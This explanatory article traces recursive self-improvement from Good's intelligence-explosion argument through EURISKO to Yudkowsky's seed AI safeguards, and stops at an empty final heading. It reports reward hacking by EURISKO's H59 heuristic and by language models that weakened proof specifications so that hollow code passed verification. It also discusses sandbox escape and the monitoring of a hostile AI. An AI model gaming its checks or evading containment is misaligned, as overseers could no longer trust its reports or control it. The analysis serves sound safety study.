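# Seed AI and recursive self-improvement: changing one's own code by trial or by proof

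## What it means for a program to change itself, and how a change can be justified

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system changes itself in ways that make it better at finding further changes. Researchers have discussed the idea since the 1960s, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, coined the term "seed AI" for a program designed to improve itself this way. For decades no program did it. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, still called it "a purely theoretical concept". By October 2026, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) could classify a long list of working methods in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*. In these methods, an agent (a language model together with the tools it needs to act) keeps and uses changes to its own instructions, memory, code or parameters.

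A system that changes its own code needs some basis for accepting one change and rejecting another. The choice of basis matters more here than in ordinary software, because the system produced by a bad change may also evaluate the next one.

### What a program can change

Self-modification means that a program changes its own code, rules or parameters. This alone is common and unremarkable. Yampolskiy's examples include computer viruses that rewrite their own code to escape detection without changing the underlying algorithm. Self-improvement is self-modification that makes the program better, as when it tunes its settings against a well-understood measure. A recursively self-improving system, in Yampolskiy's phrase, "gets better at getting better". The new version that a change produces is called the successor, and it may share nearly all of its code with the previous version or almost none.

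A present-day agent can change the code around its model, the model's parameters, or the procedure that chooses changes. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, call the surrounding code the scaffold, which includes the prompts, memory, tools and control logic that turn a model into an agent. Scaffold changes are typically quick and easy to reverse. Parameters are the numbers a model acquires in training. Changing them is slower, but the gains last longer and apply to more tasks.

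The procedure that chooses changes is easiest to see in the notation of Zhou and colleagues, who write one round of improvement (slightly simplified) as

Aₜ₊₁ = R(Aₜ, F(P(Aₜ)))

Here Aₜ is the current system, P proposes a candidate, F gathers feedback on it, and R decides whether to retain it according to an acceptance criterion. If people write P, F and R once and never change them, the system may get steadily better at its tasks without getting better at improving. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) therefore makes recursion depend on whether a retained change alters how the next improvement comes about. A system that can rewrite F or R can also change the standard by which it judges all later candidates.

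How far a system can improve through scaffold changes alone is debated. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) treats a system as frozen parameters plus changeable code, and assumes that for any given parameters there is a limit to the quality a scaffold can reach. Under this assumption, once rewriting the code stops opening up new possibilities, the system levels off at or below that limit, and only a change to the model itself can raise the limit. Nobody knows where the assumed limit lies for a given model.

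### Good's argument

The argument for expecting large effects from self-improvement goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers often leave out that condition.

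*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) sets out the premises of this reasoning. One is that intelligence can be compared between systems. Another is that nothing stops the machines from using their abilities, whether disaster, lack of inclination or deliberate prevention. A third is that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design successors. Without this premise, each machine could design a better one while the improvements shrank toward nothing. Yampolskiy describes a case where the proportion fails. A program that optimises other programs for speed might gain 20% the first time it is run on its own source code, 3% the second time, and nothing after a few more rounds. According to the Alignment Forum's entry on the subject, each recursive step will yield exponentially more than the last, but this is a forecast about particular systems and does not follow from the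 definition.

Good did not say how anyone would check the later designs. He wrote of ultraintelligent machines in his abstract, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" If people cannot foresee the design, they need some other reason to accept it.

### Replacing a sorting routine on a rule of thumb

A very small change is enough to show what the possible reasons are. Suppose a program keeps a list of ideas for improving itself, each with a score, and sorts the list many times a day so as to try the best idea first. It writes a new sorting routine and has to decide whether to install it. (If the new routine is faster, the program has a little more time for its ideas, so the change is recursive, in a very thin sense.)

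In heuristic self-modification, a program accepts a new routine because a rule of thumb, past experience or a score suggests that it will help. This takes almost no computation, since the program needs only the rule, and with good rules the program will often be right. One such rule is that fewer instructions make code faster. *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond* (2022), an engineer's account of replacing the standard sorting routine of the C++ language, describes a version for three elements that uses 17 machine instructions instead of 18. Its author doubts that the difference would show in any benchmark, because the processor overlapped the removed instruction with other work anyway.

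Scores are better evidence than rules, but they depend on the inputs tested. Quicksort, the method behind the original C++ routine, picks one element as a pivot, splits the rest into smaller and larger, and repeats the process on each part. This is fast on ordinary lists, so a score from random lists would not reveal how slow the routine can be. The same account includes a short program that answers each comparison so that every split is lopsided. With 6,400 elements, the old routine then makes 10,262,323 comparisons, where a well-behaved method would make about 81,000.

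### Testing the new routine in isolation

A more careful program would first run the new routine in a separate, restricted environment, where a crash does no damage, and install it only if it does well there. The program would also need test lists and a way to tell right results from wrong ones. Such testing catches many faults that a rule of thumb misses, including faults that nobody has a theory about.

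Testing can still miss faults in cases the tests leave out. In the C++ library that the Google account describes, the sorting routine used one method for up to 30 simple elements and another for longer lists. Programmers had been testing on short lists, which sorted without trouble even when their comparison function wrongly rated an element as smaller than itself. With the same faulty function, a list of 31 could crash the program.

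The replacement at Google also caused a problem that no test of the sorting routine by itself could have revealed. C++ does not specify the order of elements that compare as equal, but other code had come to depend on the order that the old routine happened to produce. The engineers looked for such cases by shuffling every list just before sorting it and running all of the company's tests dozens of times. A couple of thousand tests depended on the order of equal elements, and the repairs took about a year. Testing found the problem only after somebody had thought of it and built a test for it. The new routine did bring savings of about 50% in benchmarks on random integers.

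Long use is also a kind of test, and it can miss errors as other tests can. Tim Peters designed the sorting routine TimSort for Python in 2002, and it later became the default in Java and Android. De Gouw and de Boer, two computer scientists at the Dutch research institute CWI, estimated that it ran on billions of devices. While trying to prove the routine correct, they found an error that could crash a program on certain large inputs.

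### Proving the new routine correct

The program could instead adopt the new routine only once it has a formal proof that the routine meets a stated criterion. A formal system consists of an exact language, axioms, which are statements taken as given, and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A short program can check a proof mechanically, but finding one may be very hard. The system is sound if every statement it can prove is true of what it describes. If the axioms contradict each other, ordinary logic allows a proof of any statement, so having a proof no longer shows that a statement is true.

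Proving that a routine works requires a specification, which is a written statement of what "works" means. De Gouw and de Boer describe it as a precondition on the input together with a postcondition on the output. For sorting, the postcondition needs two parts: the output must be in order, and it must contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. Without the second part, a routine that always returned an empty list would be provably correct, since an empty list is in order. *VeGo* (2026), on a tool for verifying programs in the Go language, checks both parts.

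*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports a task in which a language model had to write, and prove correct, a function that sorts a list and removes duplicates. The specification required that, for every number x, x is in the output exactly when x is in the input and occurs once in the output. The model wrote a function that returns the empty list. When the output is empty, both sides of this condition are false for every x, so the condition holds and the proof checker accepted the result. The proof was valid, but the specification had one clause in the wrong place.

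Tests do not always expose an omission in the specification. In an example from *VeriContest* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a search program that passed every functional test and came with a valid proof, but the model had reduced the specification to require only that the result contain two items. The proof therefore gave almost no reason to think the program worked, and neither the tests nor the verification alone would have exposed the gap.

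When the specification is good, a proof covers more than any number of trials, because it applies to every input that meets the precondition. TimSort finds stretches of the list that are already in order and merges them. It sets aside a fixed amount of memory on the assumption that the lengths of those stretches satisfy a certain inequality, but the routine checked the inequality only for the last three stretches. The attempt to prove the program correct failed at this step, which led de Gouw and de Boer to an input that crashed it. They changed the routine to check four stretches and proved the new version correct, which took more than two million inference steps and thousands of manual ones. The method can also work for efficient code. In *Formally Verifying an Efficient Sorter*, Beckert, Sanders and colleagues completed a proof for one of the fastest general-purpose sorting routines.

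A proof covers only what the specification and the axioms contain. The axioms describe an idealised programming language on an idealised machine, so they don't account for a faulty memory chip. The C++ specification for sorting doesn't fix the order of equal elements, so a new sorting routine at Google could have been proved correct and still have broken a couple of thousand tests. A proof that the new routine sorts correctly also gives no reason to prefer it to the old one, which sorts correctly too. To justify the change, the program would have to prove that it makes things better by the program's own measure of value. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, requires such a proof for every rewrite.

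### How small risks add up

All three grounds can let a harmful change through, and a self-improving system makes many changes. Suppose that each accepted change is harmful with probability p, independently of the others. One change is harmless with probability 1 − p, and n changes are all harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one harmful change is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

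With p = 1% and n = 100, the chance of at least one bad change is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. It passes 50% at the 69th change and is above 99% after 500. Keeping it to 5% over a hundred changes would require a p of about 0.05%, or one bad change in two thousand. For any fixed p above zero, the chance approaches 100% as the number of changes grows.

If each of a hundred changes has a 1% risk of being harmful, treating those risks as independent is a simplification that can make the probability of at least one harmful change look too high or too low. When the same tests judge every change, they have the same blind spot every time. In the extreme case, one hidden flaw makes either all hundred changes harmful or none, so the probability of at least one is only 1%, but the harm is a hundred times as great when it occurs. At the other extreme, if no two changes can both be harmful, the probability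 is 100%.

The value of p can also change. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) examines how selection and inheritance can sustain or amplify a risk from one version to the next. For example, if the fiftieth change weakens the acceptance procedure and raises p from 1% to 5%, the chance that the next fifty changes are all harmless falls from about 61% to about 8%. A good change to the procedure would lower p for all later changes, which is the hope behind improving it.

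The formula also counts harmful changes that somebody later finds and reverses. If the system or its overseers catch and undo a fraction r of them before they do damage, p(1 − r) replaces p, and with r = 90% the figure of 63% drops to just under 10%. Google's engineers could undo their changes, and in a couple of places they restored the old routine until the affected teams could adapt. But repairs can also be wrong. According to CWI, an earlier fix for the error in TimSort had not removed it. Some damage, such as lost data, remains after the repair. A change that disables the tests or deletes the old version removes the means of undoing it, so r is close to zero for such changes.

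## EURISKO, a program that rewrote its own heuristics, 1976–1984

EURISKO was a program that created and altered the rules it used to make discoveries. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, conceived it in 1976 and worked on it into the early 1980s. The discussion site LessWrong calls it one of the first recursively self-improving systems, and Yudkowsky later treated it as a starting point for seed AI. EURISKO judged changes almost entirely by heuristics, keeping a new rule as long as its results looked good.

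### AM and its limit

EURISKO grew out of AM, Lenat's earlier program for exploring elementary mathematics. *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (Lenat, 1977) describes how AM started with about a hundred concepts from set theory and some 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb for what to try next. AM worked through a queue of small tasks, each stored with reasons for doing it. Within an hour it had arrived at hundreds of known concepts and theorems, including arithmetic and the theorem that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way.

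AM did much of this by making small edits to code. For each concept, it held a short LISP program that tested whether something was an example. The test for "set of sets" checked that a thing was a set and that each of its elements was a set. When AM replaced "set" with "list", it had a test for lists of lists and could then look for examples and patterns. A surprisingly large share of such edits produced concepts that a mathematician would recognise.

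As AM built concepts on top of concepts, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and editing them stopped producing useful results. Lenat thought at the time that AM had reached new fields without any heuristics made for them. It seemed simple to fix this by treating heuristics as one more field and letting the program discover those too. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983), the main account of the new program, reports that the first attempts repeatedly went badly. Each heuristic had an IF part and a THEN part, some of which were more than a page of code, and a blind edit to that much code usually breaks it.

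### Units, slots and Worth

Lenat responded by splitting the heuristics into small pieces. EURISKO stored everything it worked with as a unit, made up of slots that held information. A heuristic had one slot for a quick test of whether it might apply, another for a slower and more exact test, and others for particular kinds of action, such as proposing a conjecture or defining a concept. Over several years, the average piece of code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to 3, and EURISKO's edits began to produce usable heuristics again.

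Another slot held a number between 0 and 1000 called Worth. In the unit for the energy gun, a weapon in a war game, the gun's Worth as a weapon started at 500 and fell to 100 because simulated battles showed that a ship with enough armour was immune to it. The unit had a separate number for its usefulness to the program, which dropped from 500 to 400 after EURISKO spent time comparing the gun with other weapons and found little.

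EURISKO chose its work from agendas, one for each broad topic, such as games or number theory. Each task had a rating based on the reasons for doing it. The program took the task with the highest rating, rechecked the reasons, gathered the heuristics that might help and ran them. It then recorded the results and the time used. It usually put a failed task back on the agenda, along with new tasks that might help it succeed later.

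Because a heuristic was a unit like any other, heuristics could examine, copy and alter one another. The loop that selected and ran tasks was a unit too. *Overview of EURISKO* (1981), by Russell Greiner, who had helped to build the language in which Lenat wrote EURISKO, states the aim that the program would produce its own heuristics, representations and control procedures for each new field. It failed to do this for control procedures. According to Lenat, EURISKO could rewrite its own control code, but doing so always caused bugs.

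### One heuristic through the cycle

Lenat describes how EURISKO changed a heuristic called H12. The program had used H12 many times, and another of its heuristics was to try generalising any operation with a long run of successes. EURISKO therefore added the task of generalising H12 to its agenda. When the task reached the top, one of the heuristics that ran on it selected H12's quick test, which joined several conditions with AND. It then made a copy of H12, called H12′, with OR in place of AND.

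The copy, H12′, passed its quick test far more often than H12 did. With two independent conditions, for example, each true in 10% of situations, AND would let through 1% of situations and OR would let through 19%. But a heuristic also had to pass a slower test before it could act, and H12′ passed that test no more often than H12. The change made the slower test run more often, with no additional successes, and didn't make the quick test noticeably faster.

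EURISKO deleted H12′ and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in any IF slot of a heuristic. Others prohibited generalising the quick test at all, or changing the main connective in any slot. Most of these were bound to be too broad, so the program followed each one only some of the time and recorded how well it worked. The rule against replacing AND with OR survived, as did a variant of the rule against generalising the quick test.

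This is recursive self-improvement on a small scale, since the surviving rules changed which edits the program would make later. EURISKO based the new prohibitions on little evidence, just one bad experience, and only the later records could show whether they were any good.

### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO's best-known results came from a war game, Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron, in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. The rules ran to well over a hundred pages. A ship had about 50 parameters with roughly 10 values each, which makes some 10⁵⁰ combinations before the rules exclude any. A fleet could have up to a hundred ships. Lenat added 146 units by hand to describe the game and started the program with a conventional fleet of twenty large ships.

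EURISKO altered fleets and ran simulated battles between them, each lasting 2 to 30 minutes. After a battle, it listed the differences between the winner and the loser and proposed several general rules, each of which would explain the result. It checked these rules against earlier battles. If more than one was left, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, then simulated battles between them. EURISKO's changes to the fleets were random at first, but the surviving rules later guided them.

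The 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. Nearly all the other finalists brought about twenty big ships with one huge gun each. In the first exchange of fire in a typical battle, EURISKO's side lost 15 ships and the enemy lost 5, which left 81 against 15. Three exchanges later it was 46 against 1. The fleet also contained a tiny, very agile ship that ordinary weapons couldn't hit. EURISKO had found this design by accident, when the only survivor of a beaten fleet was a lifeboat that the enemy repeatedly failed to hit.

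By Lenat's account, the fleet won the national tournament in July 1981, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before. The organisers then changed the rules, removing most of the fleet's advantages, but a new EURISKO fleet, fast and unarmoured, won again in 1982. The program had kept a general heuristic from the first year, that the best design is usually near but not at an extreme, and this helped it find one of the new ships quickly. This is the clearest case in the Traveller work of an earlier discovery improving later search.

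Lenat acknowledges that the program found loopholes in the game, not principles of naval design. For instance, under the rules, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and did no harm. This was a success because the aim was to win the tournament, and EURISKO improved its fleets by the simulator's standard.

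### How much Lenat contributed

The fleet work took 1,300 hours of computing time. After about every 12 of those hours, or roughly a hundred times in all, Lenat went through the results, removed heuristics that he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those that he understood and liked. He credited the win about 60% to himself and 40% to EURISKO, and added that neither could have won alone.

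The percentages are Lenat's impression, and he reports no run without his pruning for comparison. According to Lenat, the program came up with all the innovative designs, while he sometimes caught faulty rules that would have wasted an enormous amount of its time. He was therefore part of the procedure that accepted and rejected changes over those 1,300 hours, and nobody knows how far the program would have got by itself.

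### Circuits, mathematics and its own code

Human help mattered in circuit design as well. *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* (Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, 1982) reports three experiments in inventing three-dimensional electronic devices. EURISKO generated a device, worked out how its outputs depended on its inputs, and tried to match this behaviour to functions it already knew. It began at the level of electric charges moving through materials and soon arrived at well-known components such as the silicon diode. James Gibbons, the project's circuit expert, judged this level too low and had the team move to whole conduction paths.

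A heuristic favouring symmetry then led to a compact device that computes two logical functions at once. Lenat gives a drawing of it but no measurements from a working chip. He estimated that about one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting, and that the circuit searches took ten times as much computing as the fleet searches.

EURISKO found less in mathematics, which people had already explored thoroughly. In about 500 hours it considered a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting, and people who later inspected those 200 agreed. Eleven of these were valuable new heuristics, but none was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory.

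EURISKO also edited some of its own LISP code. LISP has a fast test, EQ, for whether two names refer to the same object in memory, and a slower one, EQUAL, for whether two objects have the same contents. EURISKO conjectured correctly that anything passing EQ also passes EQUAL. It then went through its own code, replacing each test with the other. Replacing EQUAL with EQ saves time, but it gives a wrong answer whenever two separate objects have the same contents. Most of these replacements were bugs, most replacements of EQ with EQUAL were useless, and only a few of the changes helped.

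Lenat compared a large program to a structure in unstable equilibrium, where a random push is far more likely to break something than to improve it. EURISKO succeeded at programming only when it changed functions that people had already divided into units and slots, where each short piece of code came with a description of its purpose.

### H59 and the heuristic that deleted itself

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, quickly reached a Worth close to the maximum of 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but couldn't see what made it so good. After watching it closely, they found that whenever the program made a conjecture with high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

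A heuristic gained Worth from the discoveries credited to it, so H59 could gain Worth without discovering anything. People now call this reward hacking, which means raising a measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure. It required no intention to cheat, because EURISKO produced many variants and kept those with high scores, and a variant that wrote to the credit list scored very well. The harm could also spread, because EURISKO preferred heuristics with higher Worth, other things being equal, and generalised those that seemed successful.

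The other failure came from what Lenat called a daring but ill-advised experiment. EURISKO created a heuristic for eliminating all machine-made heuristics, on the grounds that they were terrible. The deletions stopped only because this heuristic happened to be among the first deleted, not because of any test or safeguard. Had it come up last, the program might have lost every heuristic it had ever made.

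Lenat found tricks like H59's particularly hard to prevent because the heuristics could change any of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he added. He eventually set aside a small layer of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

A layer like this stops a heuristic from rewriting whatever is inside it. If the code that assigns credit is there, a rule such as H59 can no longer add its name at will. But Lenat doesn't list what the layer contained, and protecting the scoring code doesn't make the score a good measure. A heuristic that produced trivial variants of a good conjecture could still gain Worth if the scoring code counted each variant as a discovery. The layer also might not have stopped the second failure, because deleting heuristics was part of EURISKO's normal work. To prevent that failure, the protected code would have had to limit deletions or keep a copy of what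 the program deleted.

The protection also prevented EURISKO from improving anything inside the layer, including any part of the acceptance procedure that Lenat had locked away. A mistake there stayed until a person corrected it.

### Why progress stalled

By 1983 Lenat had changed his mind about why AM had worked. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), he and John Seely Brown gave a crucial role in both programs to representation, the form in which a program writes down its concepts. LISP grew out of mathematics, so a short piece of LISP often expresses a useful mathematical idea, and a small edit often produces another. AM had been searching among short LISP programs, many of which happened to be good mathematics. Lenat wrote in 1983 that this made AM's success look "much more like a fluke".

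Heuristics have no such natural fit with LISP. Lenat had to create one, and he kept having to invent slots to make each piece of code short again. EURISKO needed about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found. The program rarely defined a slot itself, though it did so when circuit designs began to have hundreds of parts, splitting the slot for parts into separate slots for gates, wires and so on. If new slots come too slowly, definitions grow long, edits fail more often, and the program levels off as AM did. Each discovery then makes the next one harder to reach, and the proportionate gains that Chalmers lists among the premises of an intelligence explosion don't appear.

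I find no controlled test of this explanation in Lenat's account. He admits that his argument is circular, because he drew his criteria for a suitable field from the same successes and failures he used them to explain. EURISKO had done best in the fleet game and circuit design, the two fields that best met the criteria. Lenat expected missing knowledge to matter too. According to LessWrong, his next large project, Cyc, began as a way to supply EURISKO with general knowledge.

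Ritchie and Hanna (1984) argued that AI research had come to depend on large, impressive programs whose theoretical content nobody had stated clearly, and that AM's techniques remained obscure despite its performance. Their article appeared in *Artificial Intelligence* directly before Lenat and Brown's. Their objection applies at least as strongly to EURISKO, where the heuristics, the slots and Lenat's pruning all changed together. Lenat's change of mind supports them, since he had built AM and watched it run, yet still took years to decide which part of it had produced its results.

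### Whether anyone can repeat the results

For about forty years, outsiders could not check Lenat's claims about EURISKO, because he kept the code private and in later decades said he no longer had a copy. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* (White_Flame, 2023), a programmer's account of finding the files, describes a history of "grand claims but few eyewitnesses". The tournament wins are the best-attested part of the story because they took place in public, and Traveller players still retell them in forum threads such as *Eurisko lives*. Lenat is the only witness to how much of the winning design came from the program. In 2009 people quarrelled over whether anyone should try to rebuild EURISKO.

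After Lenat died in August 2023, a programmer called White_Flame searched for file names printed in Lenat's thesis and found AM, EURISKO and Traveller files in an archive from Stanford's AI laboratory. A password had protected them until his death. Another programmer, seveno4, has since published a version, *EURISKO*, with instructions for running it in Medley Interlisp, a revived form of the LISP system that Lenat used. White_Flame reports that this took "almost no changes".

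The recovery establishes whether the program existed and whether it runs, but repeating the results is harder. The files come from Stanford, while Lenat ran the fleet designs on Xerox machines, so they may not be the version that won. A modern computer could quickly repeat 1,300 hours of 1981 computing, but a new run would lack Lenat's hundred or so inspections, and anyone who took his place might make different choices. The units may be more informative. Each had a slot naming the person or heuristic that created it, so any that survive from the tournament runs could show which design rules the program wrote and which Lenat typed in.

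## The seed AI proposal and its safeguards, 2000–2008

Almost nobody reused EURISKO's design. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, found this surprising, since programmers normally collect useful methods and self-modifying heuristics could at least have helped to tune other programs. He had a more ambitious aim, a program that understood its own code well enough to redesign it. He had described such a program in *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (2000) and again in *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001). The second text supplied the theory of AI for *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a near-book-length design for keeping a self-improving system benevolent. No running program accompanied any of these proposals.

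### A program that knows what its code is for

Yudkowsky defines a seed AI as "an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Self-understanding means that the program can connect a piece of code to its purpose, and that purpose to what the whole system has to do. EURISKO came close to this only where people had divided its code into labelled slots.

Understanding matters because some improvements need several changes at once. Evolution can find a thousand small changes that each help a little, but it rarely finds two that are harmful separately but helpful together. Yudkowsky's example is the genetic code, which uses 64 three-letter words for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Evolution has not reassigned a spare word to a new amino acid, because that would break nearly everything built on the old meaning without millions of simultaneous changes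 elsewhere. Programmers routinely plan coordinated changes, and a program that understood its own design could do the same.

### Weak and strong self-improvement

Yudkowsky compares self-improving processes by separating the improver from the content it works on. In weak self-improvement, the improver stays roughly constant while the content grows and makes its own further growth easier. In human culture, for example, knowledge helps people gain more knowledge, but their brains have hardly changed in fifty thousand years. In strong self-improvement, better content makes the improver more intelligent. A seed AI would be a strong case because its code is both the content and the improver.

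Culture has grown exponentially, but he does not conclude that a seed AI would. Culture began with a powerful improver, whereas a seed AI would begin with a very weak one. Its progress might be slower than exponential at first and faster later. A toy model, which is not his, shows how much is open. Let x be the system's ability, growing at the rate

dx/dt = c·xᵃ

where c is a positive constant and a measures how much ability helps in finding the next improvement. With a = 1, growth is exponential. With a = ½, x eventually grows only as the square of time. With a = 2, x becomes infinite at a finite date, which in practice means that something outside the model, such as a shortage of hardware, takes over before then.

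Yudkowsky also warned that recursion is "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI". A program with little intelligence can understand only small parts of itself, so at first it would have to work on those, using simple measures of success supplied by its programmers. Nearly all the early progress would come from the programmers, who would have to solve most of the problem of general intelligence before self-improvement contributed much.

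### The epochs

Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to pass through several stages, or epochs, which he tracked on separate scales. Three of the scales are as follows.

| Epoch | What the AI can do with its own code | What its self-improvements lead to | Its share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Rewrite code without changing the algorithm | A fixed set of routines finds what it can, then stops | No more than an ordinary optimising compiler contributes |
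| Second | Swap algorithms that serve the same simple purpose | More computing finds more, at exponentially rising cost | A few components, too little to speed up the project |
| Third | Link a measure of usefulness to an algorithm, and so invent and test new ones | Many small improvements are always in view, but only the programmers open up new kinds | Significant, though the programmers' creativity drives progress |
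| Fourth | Link an idea of intelligence as a whole to source code | Some improvements make the AI clever enough to find new kinds | The same kind of work as the programmers', who are better at it or have more time |

An optimising compiler is a program that makes other programs faster without changing what they do. To reach the second epoch on the first scale, an AI would have to recognise, for example, that two differently built lists serve the same purpose. EURISKO often failed even the first-epoch test, because most of its replacements of EQUAL with EQ changed what the code did.

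The scales need not advance together. An AI might be far less capable than people overall and still program better than they do, particularly if its designers gave it something like a sense for code, as people have a sense for shapes. Yudkowsky also cautions, at both the third and fourth epochs, that an AI able to invent an algorithm may still not invent one as good as its programmers could.

Yudkowsky's list stops just before the AI equals its programmers. The obvious next epochs are equality and then superiority, a subject he described as taboo among AI researchers at the time. Past some point, each round of improvements would reveal enough new ones for the process to continue without people. He compared this to a row of dominoes. If each improvement leads on average to r more, one initial improvement produces a total of 1/(1 − r), counting itself. The total is 2 when r is 0.5 and 10 when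 r is 0.9, and it has no limit once r reaches 1. Near the threshold, a slight change in r makes a very large difference to the total. Yudkowsky admitted he had no idea where the threshold was or how fast progress would be beyond it.

### A ban that loosens as the AI learns

*Creating Friendly AI* reprints Lenat's account of H59, the heuristic that took credit for other heuristics' discoveries, and of the heuristic that deleted itself. Yudkowsky called the problem of a self-modifying system damaging its own goals "literally the oldest problem in Friendly AI". He thought Lenat's solution, a layer of code the program could not alter, would probably work in the early stages of any AI, but not permanently.

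Yudkowsky's replacement starts out almost as strict. The AI treats any change that explicitly refers to its goal system as possibly dangerous, and does not make the change if it cannot predict the consequences. The ban would be a piece of knowledge, vouched for by the programmers, that such changes will probably do harm, rather than locked code like Lenat's. As the AI gets better at predicting the effects of particular changes, it can start to allow some of them. Yudkowsky argued that this loosens the ban at the right time, because an AI that understands what its goal system is for can both improve it and see which changes would be disastrous.

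The proposal also depends on a different way of making decisions. Suppose the AI gives a subgoal a 90% chance of serving its main goal. Raising the stored number to 100% would make the AI spend more effort on that subgoal, whether or not the subgoal deserved it. A heuristic in EURISKO could inflate its own value in a similar way. In Yudkowsky's design, subgoals cannot act on their own. One central process judges every change by its predicted effect on the main goals, so the AI has no reason to inflate the number, provided that it predicts far enough ahead to include the harm to everything else.

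The first weakness is that a program may not recognise a dangerous change. H59 wrote its own name into lists of discoverers, and a program might not have classed those lists as part of its goal system. A more serious weakness is that somebody has to decide when the AI predicts well enough. Elsewhere in the same book, Yudkowsky considers safeguards against an AI that hides its workings from its programmers. He rejects blocking only the attempts that the AI's future self considers unjustified, since the main danger is that the future self will be wrong. The same objection applies to a ban that relaxes when the AI judges its own predictions to be good.

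His partial answer was that a young AI should follow its programmers' decisions even when they look mistaken, after objecting as strongly as it can, because at that stage people are more likely to be right. This puts human judgement back into the procedure for accepting changes. But it stops working at about the point where the ban is supposed to loosen, when the AI has become the better judge.

### Testing one part at a time

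Yudkowsky discussed testing changes module by module mainly in connection with directed evolution, a method he disliked, in which a system produces many variants of a program, tests them and keeps the best. Evolution in nature has to test whole animals, but a software project can give each module its own measure of success, then change and test that module in isolation. In *Milestones for GISAI*, Yudkowsky (2001) likewise proposed that the parts of a seed AI should first be built to work in isolation, and then all together in a single thought that the programmers have planned in advance.

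Small parts take little computing to test, which gives an AI several ways to search for improvements. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI with 1,000 units of computing, where each test uses 10. It could put 990 units into designing one very good candidate and then test it, design ten candidates with 90 units each or fifty with 10 units each, or test a hundred blind mutations. The more intelligent the AI, the better it looks to design fewer candidates more carefully. He saw directed evolution as a tool for infant AIs and found it hard to imagine a mature AI using it for anything larger than a sorting routine.

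He also objected on safety grounds, because selection removes whatever the tests don't measure. If a project breeds AIs by how well they play chess, they will lose any concern for people, since it doesn't help them win. Testing each module separately reduces this danger, because a mutation that interferes with the goal system should show up as a faulty component. The project can also exclude the goal system from mutation altogether. He still judged directed evolution much less safe than deliberate self-modification.

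His own remarks on evolution imply a weakness in testing by module. If two changes help only when made together, separate tests will reject both. Two parts can also pass their own tests but fail in combination, as when Google's new sorting routine disrupted code that depended on the old one.

### Wisdom tournaments

Because tests of known problems give little assurance about unknown ones, Yudkowsky proposed wisdom tournaments, in which an AI examines how it would behave if its mind were altered. It might solve a problem, then solve it again with some of its knowledge or skills suppressed. In the harshest version, the altered AI runs on unreliable simulated hardware and has false information about facts and ethics, randomly damaged software, and "an instinct to kill and destroy". If it remains benevolent under these conditions, it has probably learned principles that hold even when things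 go wrong.

The lessons have to be general, because an AI could pass any particular tournament by adding a rule containing the right answer. Yudkowsky asks for a method that the AI could plausibly have had beforehand, using no more advance knowledge of the answer than a human programmer had when first solving the problem. Software testers today face the same difficulty when a program has had prior access to the test.

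Yudkowsky considered it vastly unsafe to hold a tournament by running the altered AI as a separate program in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what the program can reach. A hostile AI would still be hostile in a sandbox, which only means that "one small barrier has been posed to the hostile AI's escape". Isolation had worked for his other purpose, testing modules, because a module has no plans of its own, but an altered AI might look for a way out.

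He admitted he was not sure how to solve this. His best idea was a "shadowself", an imagined version of the AI whose thoughts exist inside the real AI's mind but carry a different label. The real AI can read every thought of the shadowself, but not vice versa. If the shadowself begins to plan to break out or influence its host, the real AI notices and stops it. Tournaments that suppress only the AI's skills would be safe enough while it was young, but those that alter its goals would have to wait until it was mature.

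That restriction undermines much of the proposal. To hold a tournament about its goals, an AI must already be able to monitor a hostile mind reliably and respond to it correctly, which is close to what the tournament was supposed to establish. Any blind spot in the real AI also affects its supervision of the shadowself. Yudkowsky does not say how to build the labels that keep the AI's thoughts separate from the shadowself's.

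He also relied on safety margins. The designers estimate how bad things might get, build one layer of safeguards for problems twice as bad, and add a second for problems ten times as bad. They treat the first layer as if it were the only one. If it ever fails, they abandon the method or at least strengthen the second layer, even though the second layer caught the problem before it did any harm. This lets the designers learn from near misses, but it assumes that a flaw will usually trip one layer before it gets past both, and a flaw that neither layer can detect gives no warning.

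### A million changes in a row

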